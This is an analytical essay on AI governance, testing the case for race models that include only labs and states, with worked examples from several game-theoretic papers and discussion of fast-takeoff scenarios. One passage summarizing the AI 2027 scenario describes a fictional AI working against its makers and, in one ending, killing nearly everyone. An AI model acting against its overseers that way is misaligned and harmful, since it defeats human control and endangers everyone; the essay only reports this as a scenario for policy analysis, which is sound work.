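# Defenses of modeling AI strategy around labs and states alone

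## Who is in the models, who is left out, and how to test the omission

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a lab is a company that trains them. People who write about where frontier AI is heading often describe labs racing one another to build stronger systems and governments, above all those of the United States and China, racing one another to have them. Such an account, whether in equations or prose, is a labs-and-states model. Only labs and governments make choices in it, not voters, customers, employees, unions, campaign groups or the people who live next to a data center.

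There are four main arguments for leaving these people out, and all four deserve to be taken seriously. Whether they are right depends on how decisions about AI have been made since 2023.

### What a strategic model is

A strategic model describes a situation in which each party's best move depends on what the others do. The usual tool is game theory, which *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes as the mathematical study of strategic decision-making. The modeller picks the players, lists the moves open to each, assigns payoffs to every combination of moves, and deliberately leaves out everything else. The modeller then looks for stable outcomes, in which no player could do better by changing only its own move.

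A race model is a game in which rivals trade safety for speed to reach a powerful technology first. AI development attracts such models because a lab that slows down to test its systems may lose to a lab that doesn't, and governments have the same worry about each other. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published the best-known early race model of AI in 2016.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, shows how simple such a model can be. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less into managing risk. One of them will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economically or militarily relevant tasks. The first country to build it receives a payoff A and the other receives B.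 If either country accelerates, the added danger reduces both payoffs by c.

Suppose A is 10, B is 4 and c is 1, and a country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a 30% chance of being first. If both keep to the baseline, each can expect 7. A country that breaks away can expect 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 − 1 = 7.2, so it accelerates. The other country reasons the same way, and both end up with 6, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 2 instead, breaking away is worth only 6.2, and mutual restraint is stable provided each side trusts the other to keep to it. In general, the dilemma holds when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is larger than c, where x is the slower country's chance of being first.

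A, B and c are payoff parameters, fixed numbers that the players take as given. A payoff parameter can stand in for an actor that the model leaves out. Abraham and colleagues don't include the public among their players, but they note that accidents caused by haste might provoke a public backlash, stall development and shrink the advantage of being first. In the example above, with c back at 1, suppose that backlash cuts the prize from 10 to 9 for a country that accelerates. Breaking away is then worth 6.5, and restraint can hold.

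### The usual cast

In many of these works, states are the only players. Roussel and colleagues model two states that choose between racing toward artificial superintelligence and pausing. They find that pausing can be in each state's own interest if the states believe that losing control of the technology would be bad enough. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reason about states that put survival first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is a prose account in which states deter one another by threatening to disable any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance.

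Other works include only firms. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that set their speed of development at every moment while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. Disaster is possible whenever the leading firm is above the threshold. When the risk is high enough, self-interest alone makes pacing the equilibrium and rules out a permanent race. A disaster harms the firms in this model only by ending their profits. Fudenberg and Koh say in a footnote that pacing would be easier to support if firms also took losses to society into account, so here too the rest of society could be represented by a number.

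Ordinary people tend to do very little in the models that include them. *Trust or Check?* (2026), which models repeated dealings between users and makers of AI systems, observes that much formal work on AI governance has concentrated on developers and regulators and has treated users' trust as a single decision to adopt or not. Modellers can include more actors, as *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) does in a game among users, developers, regulators and a "commentariat" that can investigate developers. Including fewer is therefore a choice that needs a defense.

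### The omitted actors and what they can do

The models leave out publics, workers and civil society organisations. These groups differ in what they can do to a lab or a government, and those differences matter more than what the groups are called.

As voters, members of the public can remove officeholders; as residents, they can oppose the local permits that a data center needs; and as consumers, they can stop buying. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) models this last power in a game where users who distrust an AI system do not adopt it. Workers, including the labs' employees, can refuse particular work or quit. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) argues that these workers become a more important place to intervene as formal AI governance retreats. Civil society organisations can sue, and they can organise pressure through campaigns, lobbying and open letters.

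Some of these means give access to a veto point, a place in a process where an actor can stop or delay a decision. Permit hearings and courts that can issue injunctions are veto points, but public consultations usually aren't. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares how the governments of the United States, Colombia and Australia asked citizens for their views on AI, and reports in its subtitle that policymakers "are not really listening".

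An opinion poll is weaker still. The political scientist Robert Dahl distinguished the base of someone's power, meaning the resources they could draw on, from the means by which they use it, and wrote that the base is "inert, passive" until someone exploits it. The public support measured in surveys is a base in this sense. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a cross-national study of public preferences, finds strong support for regulating AI and for public authority over self-regulation by companies. It also finds that the American approach, which emphasizes innovation and the market, is the least consistent with what the public wants, Americans included. A defender of labs-and-states models could fairly cite that as evidence for their side, since the majority exists and policy has not followed it.

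### Four arguments for leaving them out

The argument from parsimony is that a model is useful because it is simple. Each added player requires assumptions about what that player wants and can do, and soon nobody can tell which assumption produced the result. Roussel and colleagues warn that extra complexity can make a model more opaque and less widely applicable. The argument depends on the factual premise that the omitted actors' effects are either small or can be represented by a payoff parameter. A case in which those actors changed the outcome in a way that no payoff parameter could represent would count against that premise.

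Salience is how much weight people give an issue when they vote or act, as distinct from what they think about it. Roussel and colleagues cite polling by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, in which 64% of Americans said that superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe. Someone can sincerely hold that view and still vote on the price of groceries. If nearly everyone does, politicians can ignore the 64%, and modelers can leave them out. This defense assumes that salience is low and will stay low. Evidence that politicians made concessions on AI because they feared losing votes would count against it, and the 2026 midterm elections are an obvious place to look.

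Another defense is that outsiders are too slow. The decisions that matter most may take days, inside a company or a president's office, while elections and lawsuits take months or years. Outsiders may also learn of a new capability late. Fudenberg and Koh examine a version of their game in which a firm's internal capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them, and a longer lag makes pacing harder to sustain because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. If a rival lab can respond too late, a county board surely can too. The argument holds only if the decisive moments are short and no one can reverse the result afterwards. It would be weaker if there were a case in which outsiders acted within the window, or if the window turned out to be a year long. It would also be weaker if the people who acted in time were employees, who are left out of the models but already work inside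 the labs.

The last argument is about compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run AI models. Training a frontier model takes so much compute that only a few companies can afford it, and a few governments can cut off the supply. On this argument, anyone without compute has no influence. Roussel and colleagues give roughly this reason for including only two players, citing the "immense concentration of computational infrastructure and talent" that superintelligence would require. The premise is that whoever controls compute determines what happens. It would be weakened if outsiders could block part of the supply, for example by getting a local permit denied. Talent fits the argument poorly because it consists of workers, who can quit.

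The arguments are independent, so someone could think the public will never care about AI and also think the key decisions will be slow.

### "Do not" and "should not"

A short list of players can reflect two different claims. The descriptive claim is that publics, workers and civil society do not affect the outcome. The normative claim is that they should not, perhaps because they lack the expertise or because a democracy should leave such matters to its elected government. Neither claim implies the other, since one can believe that voters have no influence over frontier AI and think this is a scandal. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* leans toward that view when it describes AI governance as "systematically misaligned with citizen demand".

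Many modellers make neither claim. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a treaty against building superintelligence is feasible as a matter of game theory, and says that it makes no claims about "messy politics". That restriction is reasonable, but it becomes a problem when a reader takes the model as a forecast, because a forecast that ignores politics assumes that politics won't change the result.

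Cases can provide evidence for or against the descriptive claim, but not about who ought to decide. The normative claim is therefore relevant to a case only where someone involved argued it.

### Three questions for each case

1. Did an omitted actor act?
2. Was that actor pivotal, meaning that the outcome would have been different without its action?
3. Could a changed payoff parameter in a labs-and-states model have captured the effect?

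It is hard to tell whether an actor was pivotal. Being pivotal is close to having power as Dahl (1957) defined it in *The Concept of Power*: A has power over B to the extent that A gets B to do what B would not otherwise do. Dahl measured power as the difference between two probabilities. If a student has a 1% chance of reading a book over the holidays, and a 99% chance once the professor threatens to fail him, the professor's power in the matter is 0.98. Dahl also required that A's act come before B's response and that there be some connection between the two, which rules out many claims of influence from the start.

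No one can observe the second probability for a single historical event, so the evidence is indirect: what the decision-maker was planning beforehand, what other pressures favored the same decision, and whether the decision was reversed once the pressure lifted. Suppose that employees protest against the release of a model, and in the same week their lab finds a security flaw that would have delayed the release anyway. The employees were not pivotal to the delay.

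The question about parameters guards against the opposite mistake, treating every influential outsider as a refutation. If customers' anger makes a reckless release less profitable, the modeller can lower the profits from recklessness and keep the model simple. This substitution is fair only if the modeller could have set the number in advance, without a separate theory of what the outsiders would do, because anyone can pick a number afterward that yields the known outcome. It works badly for an actor who bargains, or whose response depends on the players' moves in ways that one number can't capture. A lawsuit that blocks an option can, at a stretch, be modelled as a very large penalty on that option, but the penalty applies only if somebody sues, and the model includes nobody who could.

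So the omission fails in a case only when an outsider was pivotal and no reasonable parameter would have done the same job.

### Mattering without acting

Asking first whether anyone acted can overlook people who influence a lab's decision without acting. For example, a lab might want to build a data center outside a small town. Its managers expect residents to fill the council chamber and the council to refuse the permit, so they quietly choose a site two counties away. The residents changed where the data center went, even though none of them had written a letter or even heard of the plan.

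This is anticipated reaction, in which a decision-maker changes course because it expects a response. Nagel (1968), in *Some questions about the concept of power*, objected that Dahl's conditions exclude it because they require a positive action from whoever holds the power. The objection seems right, so a "no" to the question about action cannot settle a case.

There is good evidence that elected officials behave like the managers in the example. *Dynamic Representation* (Stimson, Mackuen and Erikson, 1995) separated two ways that American public opinion affects policy. Elections replace the people in office, and the people in office look ahead to the next election and adjust. The study found that policy in the House, the Senate, the presidency and the Supreme Court responded to changes in public opinion, though by different routes and to different degrees. However, it measured the electorate's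 general policy preference, and a politician who follows that preference may still feel free to ignore public opinion on one technical subject.

Anyone can claim that fear of the public lay behind a decision, so a claim of anticipated reaction needs evidence, such as a document, a reversal or an admission, that the decision-maker expected a response and had been heading toward a different choice. Where that evidence exists, it often supports the case for modeling only labs and states. If a manager has already taken the residents' anger into account, the model may need only a parameter in the manager's payoffs to represent it, without adding the residents as players.

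Most of the cases that can help answer these questions are American, because many of the leading labs are in the United States and its courts, states and local boards give outsiders an unusual number of veto points. The results may therefore not carry over to China or Europe.

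## Parsimony: race models with and without a public

Modelers who leave out the public assume that a model with few actors will explain the outcome about as well as one with many. Social scientists debated this kind of assumption for decades before anyone applied it to AI, and defenders of labs-and-states models can borrow arguments from the economist Milton Friedman and the international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz.

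### Why a theory may leave people out

Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, answered critics who called economic theory unrealistic because it treated people as selfish calculators. He argued that a good theory explains a lot with a little, so its assumptions are bound to be unrealistic, and that it should be judged by its predictions. An expert billiard player doesn't solve equations before each shot, but someone who predicts the shots by assuming that he does will usually be right. On this view, a race model isn't refuted by the fact that real governments contain parties, ministries and legislators. The critic has to show that the model predicts badly and that a model that includes them predicts better.

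Waltz made a related argument about states in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He wanted to explain patterns that recur across centuries, such as the tendency of states to balance against any state that grows too strong. Monarchies, democracies and dictatorships have all done this. If such different states behave alike, the cause probably lies outside them, and Waltz found it in their situation, where no higher authority protects them and some are stronger than others. So he left out domestic politics, much as an economist explaining a market price leaves out what happens in each firm's boardroom. People who model an AI race between states reason in the same way. They think that whoever governs in Washington or Beijing will be afraid that the other side will win the race.

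These are good arguments, but they establish less than defenders of race models need. Friedman's standard requires checkable predictions, and the main prediction of a race model is about an event that hasn't happened and may happen only once. For now, people can check only smaller predictions, such as whether a lab slows down when its rivals don't. Waltz insisted that a theory of international politics is not a theory of foreign policy. It describes the pressures on every state but doesn't predict what one government will decide in a particular year. Most questions about AI strategy concern such decisions. For example, knowing that great powers tend to compete doesn't help much in predicting whether the United States will sign an agreement to pause AI development.

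The standard reply to Waltz comes from the political scientist Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988). Putnam thought it fruitless to debate whether domestic politics determines international relations or the reverse, because the answer is "Both, sometimes", and he wanted to know when and how. He described a negotiation as two games that a leader plays at once, one against foreign governments and the other against people at home who must ratify the result. Ratification can be formal, like a Senate vote on a treaty, or informal. Putnam called the set of agreements that a leader could get ratified the leader's win-set. Two countries can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

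For example, suppose two governments are negotiating over how long to pause the training of the largest AI models. One thinks a pause of less than nine months is useless. The other country's president would accept anything up to two years, but its legislature won't ratify more than six months. In a model of two unitary states where the president's preferences stand for the whole country, there is plenty of room for a deal, but adding the legislature to the model eliminates it.

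A defender of parsimony can answer that setting the country's limit at six months leaves two players and gives the right prediction, which is true if the limit is fixed. But negotiators spend much of their effort trying to change such limits. The president can buy votes with spending in the right districts, the foreign government can offer something to the group blocking the deal, and either side can exaggerate its trouble at home to get better terms. Putnam's main example was the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let its domestic oil price rise. He argued that each government made its concession because a faction inside it already wanted the policy and used the foreign pressure to win the argument. A modeller who treated West Germany as one player would have to conclude that it gave way to that pressure.

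### A race between two teams

The same question comes up in models of AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the technical report behind their 2016 article, presents a model small enough to solve by hand. Several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

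A team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster. Only the teams make choices, and the model has no government. In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the model on the forum LessWrong, a reader suggested adding a regulator as a parameter.

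Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by dropping its own safety below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth just under s − Δ to the runner-up, because that is the chance that its AI turns out safe. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore stays behind as long as

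s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can keep without losing the race, so it chooses s = min(1, Δ/e). With a lead (Δ) of 0.3 and an enmity (e) of 1, safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is 0.5, safety rises to 0.6.

Armstrong and colleagues also average the risk over all the leads that chance might produce. For two bitter enemies (e = 1) whose capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, their formula gives a two-thirds chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance is five sixths. A less obvious result is that the teams are safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. For the same two enemies, the chance of disaster is then one half. A modeller who had started with voters, unions and courts would probably never have noticed this, which is a large part of what people mean when they defend simple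 models.

### Adding a public to the race

Armstrong and colleagues don't include a public, but adding one takes a single extra term. The extension that follows is an illustration and not a result from their paper. Suppose that a team that wins with less safety than its rival can expect a public penalty k. This might consist of lost customers, lawsuits or a hostile Congress, and k already allows for the chance that none of these happens. Overtaking is now worth s − Δ − k to the runner-up, and the same steps give

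s = min(1, (Δ + k)/e).

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, a penalty of 0.2 raises the leader's safety from 0.3 to 0.5. Averaged over random capabilities, the penalty lowers the chance of disaster for the two enemies from 67% to 47%.

This is a success for parsimony, because a single parameter captures the public's anticipated reaction. The public makes the race much safer without becoming a player, and no one ever incurs the penalty, because the runner-up no longer has a reason to overtake.

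Fixing k is a problem because the public might instead punish the winner in proportion to how much safety it gave up relative to its rival. Suppose the penalty is two thirds of that gap. At a lead of 0.3, the runner-up must go 0.3 below the leader's safety to overtake, so the penalty is 0.2 and the leader's safety is 0.5, as before. When the lead is almost zero, a flat penalty still holds the leader's safety at about 0.2. With the proportional penalty, safety falls to about zero, because the runner-up can overtake by giving up very little safety and so faces almost no penalty. A modeller who had seen only races with a lead of 0.3 couldn't tell these two publics apart, yet they lead to very different results in a close race, which is the kind people worry about most. The modeller could replace the fixed number with a rule, but would first need to know how the public responds.

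Labs can also spend money to change the penalty. Suppose the runner-up could hire lobbyists and lawyers for 0.05 to make the penalty disappear. It would rather pay 0.05 than 0.2, so its effective penalty is now only 0.05, and the leader's safety drops to 0.35 even though the public is just as angry as before. The leader has the opposite interest. The full penalty raised the value of the race to the leader from 0.3 to 0.5, so it would gain by giving anything up to 0.2 to a campaign for tougher rules. The penalty now depends on a political contest in which legislators and campaign groups decide what to accept and from whom. A modeler could still represent the result with one number, but would have to work out the contest first.

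Concealment has a similar effect, because the public can punish only the shortcuts it hears about. If labs can hide four out of five, the expected penalty falls from 0.2 to 0.04. An employee who talks to a journalist can raise it again.

That employee might also affect the race in a way that k can't represent. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of capabilities made a bitter two-team race more dangerous. Leaking that a lab skipped a safety test raises the penalty and makes the race safer, but leaking the test scores of an unreleased model may show two rivals how close they are and make the race more dangerous. The size of this added danger depends on how much labs already know, because in the paper's safest case, teams don't know even their own capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that real teams were nearly that ignorant, since nobody knew how hard AI would be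 to build or which route would work. Labs today may know more. The effect of leaking scores works through what the players know, so no change to their payoffs would reproduce it.

### The public in two models from 2026

The model by Roussel and colleagues depends more openly on public opinion than other recent models of races between states. Its two states choose between racing toward superintelligence and pausing, based on four variables: the gap in capability between them, the winner's advantage, the cost C of losing control of the technology, and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build it. Roussel and colleagues call these the "minimal set" needed to analyze a moratorium. A state runs a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins by racing and no risk if it wins while pausing.

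C is how bad a government thinks a catastrophe would be, measured against a safe win, which is worth 1. Suppose two states are evenly matched, the prize is winner-takes-all and uncertainty is low (0.1 on the model's scale). The model's formulas then imply that both states race if C is below about 1.6. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause, and above 8.9 each will pause whatever the other does. So the prediction depends heavily on the two governments' estimates of C.

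Roussel and colleagues cite opinion polls as part of their evidence that the perceived cost is rising. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, and in a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Americans thought that AI threatened humanity's future. They concede that public concern doesn't necessarily change policy, but they also cite government actions: President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park the following month, and the new AI safety institutes.

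This argument has a gap, because C is what a government believes, a poll measures what citizens believe, and nothing in the model connects the two. The connection is also less steady than the list of government actions suggests. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, on the first day of his second term. Voters had changed the government, though the evidence about catastrophic risk was the same as the day before. Few of them had voted with AI in mind, so their effect on American AI policy was largely accidental. A defender of the two-state model could treat this as a random change in C that may occur every four years, which would be good enough for many purposes.

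Roussel and colleagues acknowledge the omission in their list of limitations. Under the heading "Nested games", they say that they treat nations as rational actors, while real policy comes from many people inside each nation who are playing games of their own. Their example is the American ruling party, which may choose short-term policies that go against the country's long-term interest because it is trying to keep the presidency. This concession is bigger than it looks, because a government that wants to win the next election has a different goal from the one in the model, and no value of C will turn one goal into the other. Still, the domestic players in their example are political parties, not workers or civil society organisations.

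*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs but not states. Three labs each choose what share of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. A faster lab is more likely to win a commercial prize, but each lab's research adds to a shared risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out what all of them stand to gain. The race covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This period lasts 18 months if the labs race and 69 months if a common rule sets the same research share for all three to maximize their joint payoff.

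Those two figures deserve different amounts of trust. Gan assumed the 18 months, along with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, based on a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose that pace. Given those inputs, the model produces the 69 months and the 6% chance of catastrophe under the common rule. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%.

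The reason for the difference lies in what a lab must gain before it accepts one more month of delay. Gan measures this by how much the extra month reduces the cumulative hazard, which is roughly the running total of risk. A racing lab accepts the month only if the reduction is at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, this comes to about 8.3%. Under the common rule it is only 0.25%, because every lab slows down together and nobody loses ground. Gan's other results show what happens when only part of this changes:

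| Situation in Gan's model | Compute spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| One lab slows to the common-rule pace | 35% at each of its two rivals | 57% |
| All labs race, with a quarter of compute on safety | 75% | 54% |
| The prize is a quarter of what labs stand to gain | 8.4% | 49% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard its research adds | 3.1% | 33% |
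| A common rule binds every lab | 0.06% | 6% |

The common rule maximizes only what the labs stand to gain. Gan leaves out both the benefits to consumers and the losses that a catastrophe would impose on everyone outside the labs, so he doesn't claim that 69 months is the best pace for society. The net effect of these omissions is hard to determine, because counting outsiders' losses would favor going slower still, while counting what consumers gain from better AI might favor going faster. The model also excludes revenue from customers during the takeoff, so a boycott wouldn't reduce a lab's payoff unless it changed the final prize.

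Yet the table is also good evidence for parsimony. If customers are likely to desert a lab that won recklessly, 

shrinking the prize from half of what the labs stand to gain to a quarter, the risk falls by about 26 points. If courts make each lab answer for all the hazard it creates, where it now counts only a third, the risk falls by 42 points. Gan presents these rows as changes to the labs' incentives, and customers and courts are only possible explanations for those changes. But a reader can find out whether a smaller prize or fuller liability would matter without modeling customers or plaintiffs.

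Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026. He concludes that it will not slow the race, because each lab can still choose its research share and gains as much as before from speeding up. The accord's audits could reduce the risk by making labs do more safety work. But if every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, racing labs would put the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. Under a common rule with the same safety share, it would be about 4%.

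The conclusion about speed is plausible, but it depends partly on leaving the public out of the model. Audits might change what labs gain from speed if bad results reached customers, courts or voters. But as Gan notes, the accord doesn't require anyone to publish the results. A labs-only model may describe the accord well because the accord gives outsiders so little to react to. If a later version of the accord made the audits public, the same model would still predict no effect on speed, but that prediction would be much less credible.

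When Gan discusses the model's limits, he mentions consumers and outside losses only because including them would change the welfare benchmark, the standard for judging an outcome. He doesn't consider that consumers, or the people who bear those losses, might change the outcome itself. He raises competition law as an obstacle to a common rule, but the model contains no government that could adopt the rule and no one who might persuade a government to do so. Compute also doubles every six months regardless of what anyone does, so residents can't slow it by blocking a data center. These omissions are acceptable in a paper about labs' incentives, but they mean that the most effective policy in the model depends entirely on people the model leaves out.

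### When users can walk away

A few models include users as players, and their results differ from those of the race models. The clearest case is *Trust AI Regulation?*, in which users decide whether to adopt an AI system, its makers whether to build it safely, and regulators whether to enforce the rules. Players copy whichever behavior is working better for others in their group rather than calculating an equilibrium, and the modellers study what results.

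In the main simulations, a user gets 4 from using a safe system and nothing from not using one. An unsafe system gives the user some fraction of 4, which is negative if the system does more harm than good. A maker earns 4 if people adopt its system, spends 0.5 to make it safe, and loses 1.5 if a regulator catches it being unsafe. A regulator receives 4 in funding when people adopt the system. It spends 0.5 to enforce the rules and another 0.5 to punish a violator.

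In the basic version, users can't tell a strict regulator from a lax one. The regulator collects its 4 either way, so it saves the cost of enforcement, and makers then save the cost of safety. Everyone ends up using unsafe AI if it is still somewhat useful, and nobody uses AI if it is harmful. Harsher punishments make no difference because the regulator doesn't impose them.

If users can see the regulator's reputation and adopt AI only if that reputation is good, a lax regulator gets nothing. Once users behave this way and makers comply, a regulator gains 3.5 by enforcing the rules, and a maker facing an enforcing regulator gains 1 by complying. Adoption, safety and enforcement then sustain one another. In general, this requires a regulator's funding to exceed the cost of enforcement and the punishment to exceed the extra cost of safety. If enforcement costs 5 instead of 0.5, regulators stop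 enforcing and the arrangement collapses. Discerning users can then do worse than trusting ones, because they refuse unsafe AI that would still have been of some use to them.

A modeller could replace the users with a parameter, setting the regulator's payoff at 4 for enforcing the rules and 0 for not enforcing them, but nobody would think of those payoffs without already having a theory of users who watch regulators and act on what they see. Someone who started with only makers and regulators, and assumed that funding arrives regardless, would predict that regulators never enforce anything.

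Later work on user trust suggests that the cost of checking is crucial. *Trust or Check?* defines trust as checking less often, and gives users five strategies, from always adopting to checking every time and leaving after a bad experience. Safe and widespread adoption can last if the penalty for unsafe AI exceeds the extra cost of safety and the cost of checking is low enough for users to check occasionally. In one set of simulations, the penalty was 0.1 and the cost of safety was 0.5, so the penalty alone would not have deterred any makers. They still converged on safe AI when the cost of checking was low, because users who had met unsafe systems stopped adopting. When a check cost 0.5, safety rose and collapsed in cycles. At a cost of 1, users mostly stopped checking, makers exploited them, and adoption collapsed.

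*Trust or Check?* is also parsimonious, but in the other direction. It includes users as players because its question is about them, and it replaces regulators with a fixed penalty. Limiting a model to a few players can be sensible, but it doesn't show who matters in the world.

There is some weak evidence to the contrary. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had language models play the game from *Trust AI Regulation?*, with one instance each as user, developer and regulator. They report that conditional trust tended to make developers and regulators less cooperative, the opposite of the earlier result. But the outcome depended on whether the players were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o or of Mistral Large, so it may reflect those two models more than how people would behave.

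A more serious problem is that the models with users contain hardly any race. *Trust AI Regulation?* acknowledges that it doesn't fully capture the competition between AI companies. Users can discipline a company that depends on their business, but a lab close to a decisive lead may be willing to lose customers for a year. Users' influence also depends on what the prize is. In Gan's model it is commercial leadership, which customers could deny to a lab they distrusted, so leaving them out is risky. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the prize is geopolitical supremacy, which customers cannot withhold. To stop a state from racing, the public would have to act through elections, courts or the supply of labor and land.

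## Speed: who decided the control of OpenAI, in 2023 and in 2025

The speed argument, that outsiders are too slow to matter, comes in two forms. The first concerns single decisions, such as whether to release a model or dismiss a chief executive, which may take only hours or days. The second concerns the whole transition from today's AI to superintelligence, which may take months (Gan's model assumes 18), so Americans who dislike how it is going may get no chance to vote before it is over.

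Either form can be true without the other. A twenty-year transition could still include a few decisions made overnight, and a law that a legislature passed years earlier could govern a nine-month transition. The evidence also differs, since labs have already made many quick decisions that anyone can examine, but there are only forecasts of how long the transition will last.

OpenAI is a good test of the first form because it has twice had to settle who controls it. This took less than five days the first time and about a year the second.

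### What the public does in the fast scenarios

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays, predicts superintelligence by about 2030. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has a financial stake in the subject. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays after OpenAI fired him in April 2024.

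Aschenbrenner expects "an insane year" in which the situation changes every week. In one of his examples, safety measurements on a new model are ambiguous, and delaying the next training run by three months would help clarify them. But according to intelligence reports, China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead. Someone has to choose quickly, with bad information. He thinks regulation might work if AI developed slowly, but that spending years on evaluations and standards won't help when events move this fast. He predicts that the American government will take charge by 2027 or 2028, that the labs will more or less voluntarily merge into a national project, and that a few hundred researchers will move to a secure site.

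The public has almost no part in this. Congress pays, and in a footnote Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials, since Congress didn't even know about the Manhattan Project. But he wants the government in charge partly because elections, courts and the constitution constrain it, while nothing comparable constrains a chief executive. The best version of the speed argument may be that citizens don't need a separate part in the decision, because they have already chosen the person who makes it.

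His favorite analogy, Covid, counts against the speed argument. He recalls that in late February 2020 almost nobody in America took Covid seriously. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. Legislators can therefore act within weeks when they are frightened enough, and voters' fears are one thing that frightens them. Since the speed of Congress depends partly on how much the public cares, the speed argument is less independent of the argument from salience than it looks.

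Believing the argument may also help make it true. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that his national-security story is performative, meaning it helps bring about the dangerous world it claims only to describe. Officials who believe there is no time for outsiders to act may well set up a secret project that leaves them no time.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) gives a more specific timeline. In this month-by-month scenario, a fictional American lab called OpenBrain has an AI that outperforms the best human programmers by March 2027, makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week by September, and has superintelligence by December. Those nine months fall between the midterm elections of November 2026 and the presidential election of November 2028. Even in the slower of the scenario's two endings, superintelligence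 arrives in April 2028, before the presidential election.

For most of 2027, the story fits the speed argument. OpenBrain keeps the White House informed because the executive branch is "basically the only actor that can stop them now". Officials know that AI is unpopular, so they offer job training and unemployment insurance and then concentrate on beating China. Rival labs ask for regulation in July, but they are too late.

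In October of the scenario *AI 2027*, a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* an internal memo warning that OpenBrain's newest AI may be working against its makers. The leak causes a huge backlash, and Congress issues subpoenas. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but drops the idea after employees protest intensely. It sets up a committee of company and government representatives to decide whether to slow down, and the story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down because of "immense public pressure" and its members' own fears. In the other, the race continues. Most Americans favor negotiating with China, but the president ignores them, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone.

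If one member had voted the other way, the committee would have been tied. So in the best-known fast scenario, the public may well be pivotal to whether humanity survives. The scenario shows only what Kokotajlo and colleagues found plausible after about 25 tabletop exercises, not how a real committee would vote. But they believed in a nine-month transition more firmly than most defenders of the speed argument do, and they still didn't think it made the public irrelevant. In the scenario, the public needed someone inside the lab to tell it what was happening. Voters as such act last, choosing a president in November 2028, seven months after superintelligence arrives.

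Kokotajlo and colleagues have since pushed back their forecast to the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence, the Irish Examiner reported in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. They revised it again in April 2026. A later start would give outsiders more time to prepare, but it wouldn't by itself lengthen the transition.

The change in what the same team recommends is more important. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the team's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, has the United States and China agree to a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the team also wants labs to be transparent about everything except the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so that outside groups can check the labs' work. The scenario treats the pace of AI as something governments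 can choose. If they can, a modeler can't take the pace as given and use it as a reason to leave out the people who might persuade governments to slow down.

### The case for a slower pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the fast scenarios altogether. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, they compared AI to electricity, which took decades to change almost everything. They restated the thesis that September in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025). They argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a lab develops it, and that individuals, companies and governments can influence the many steps in between.

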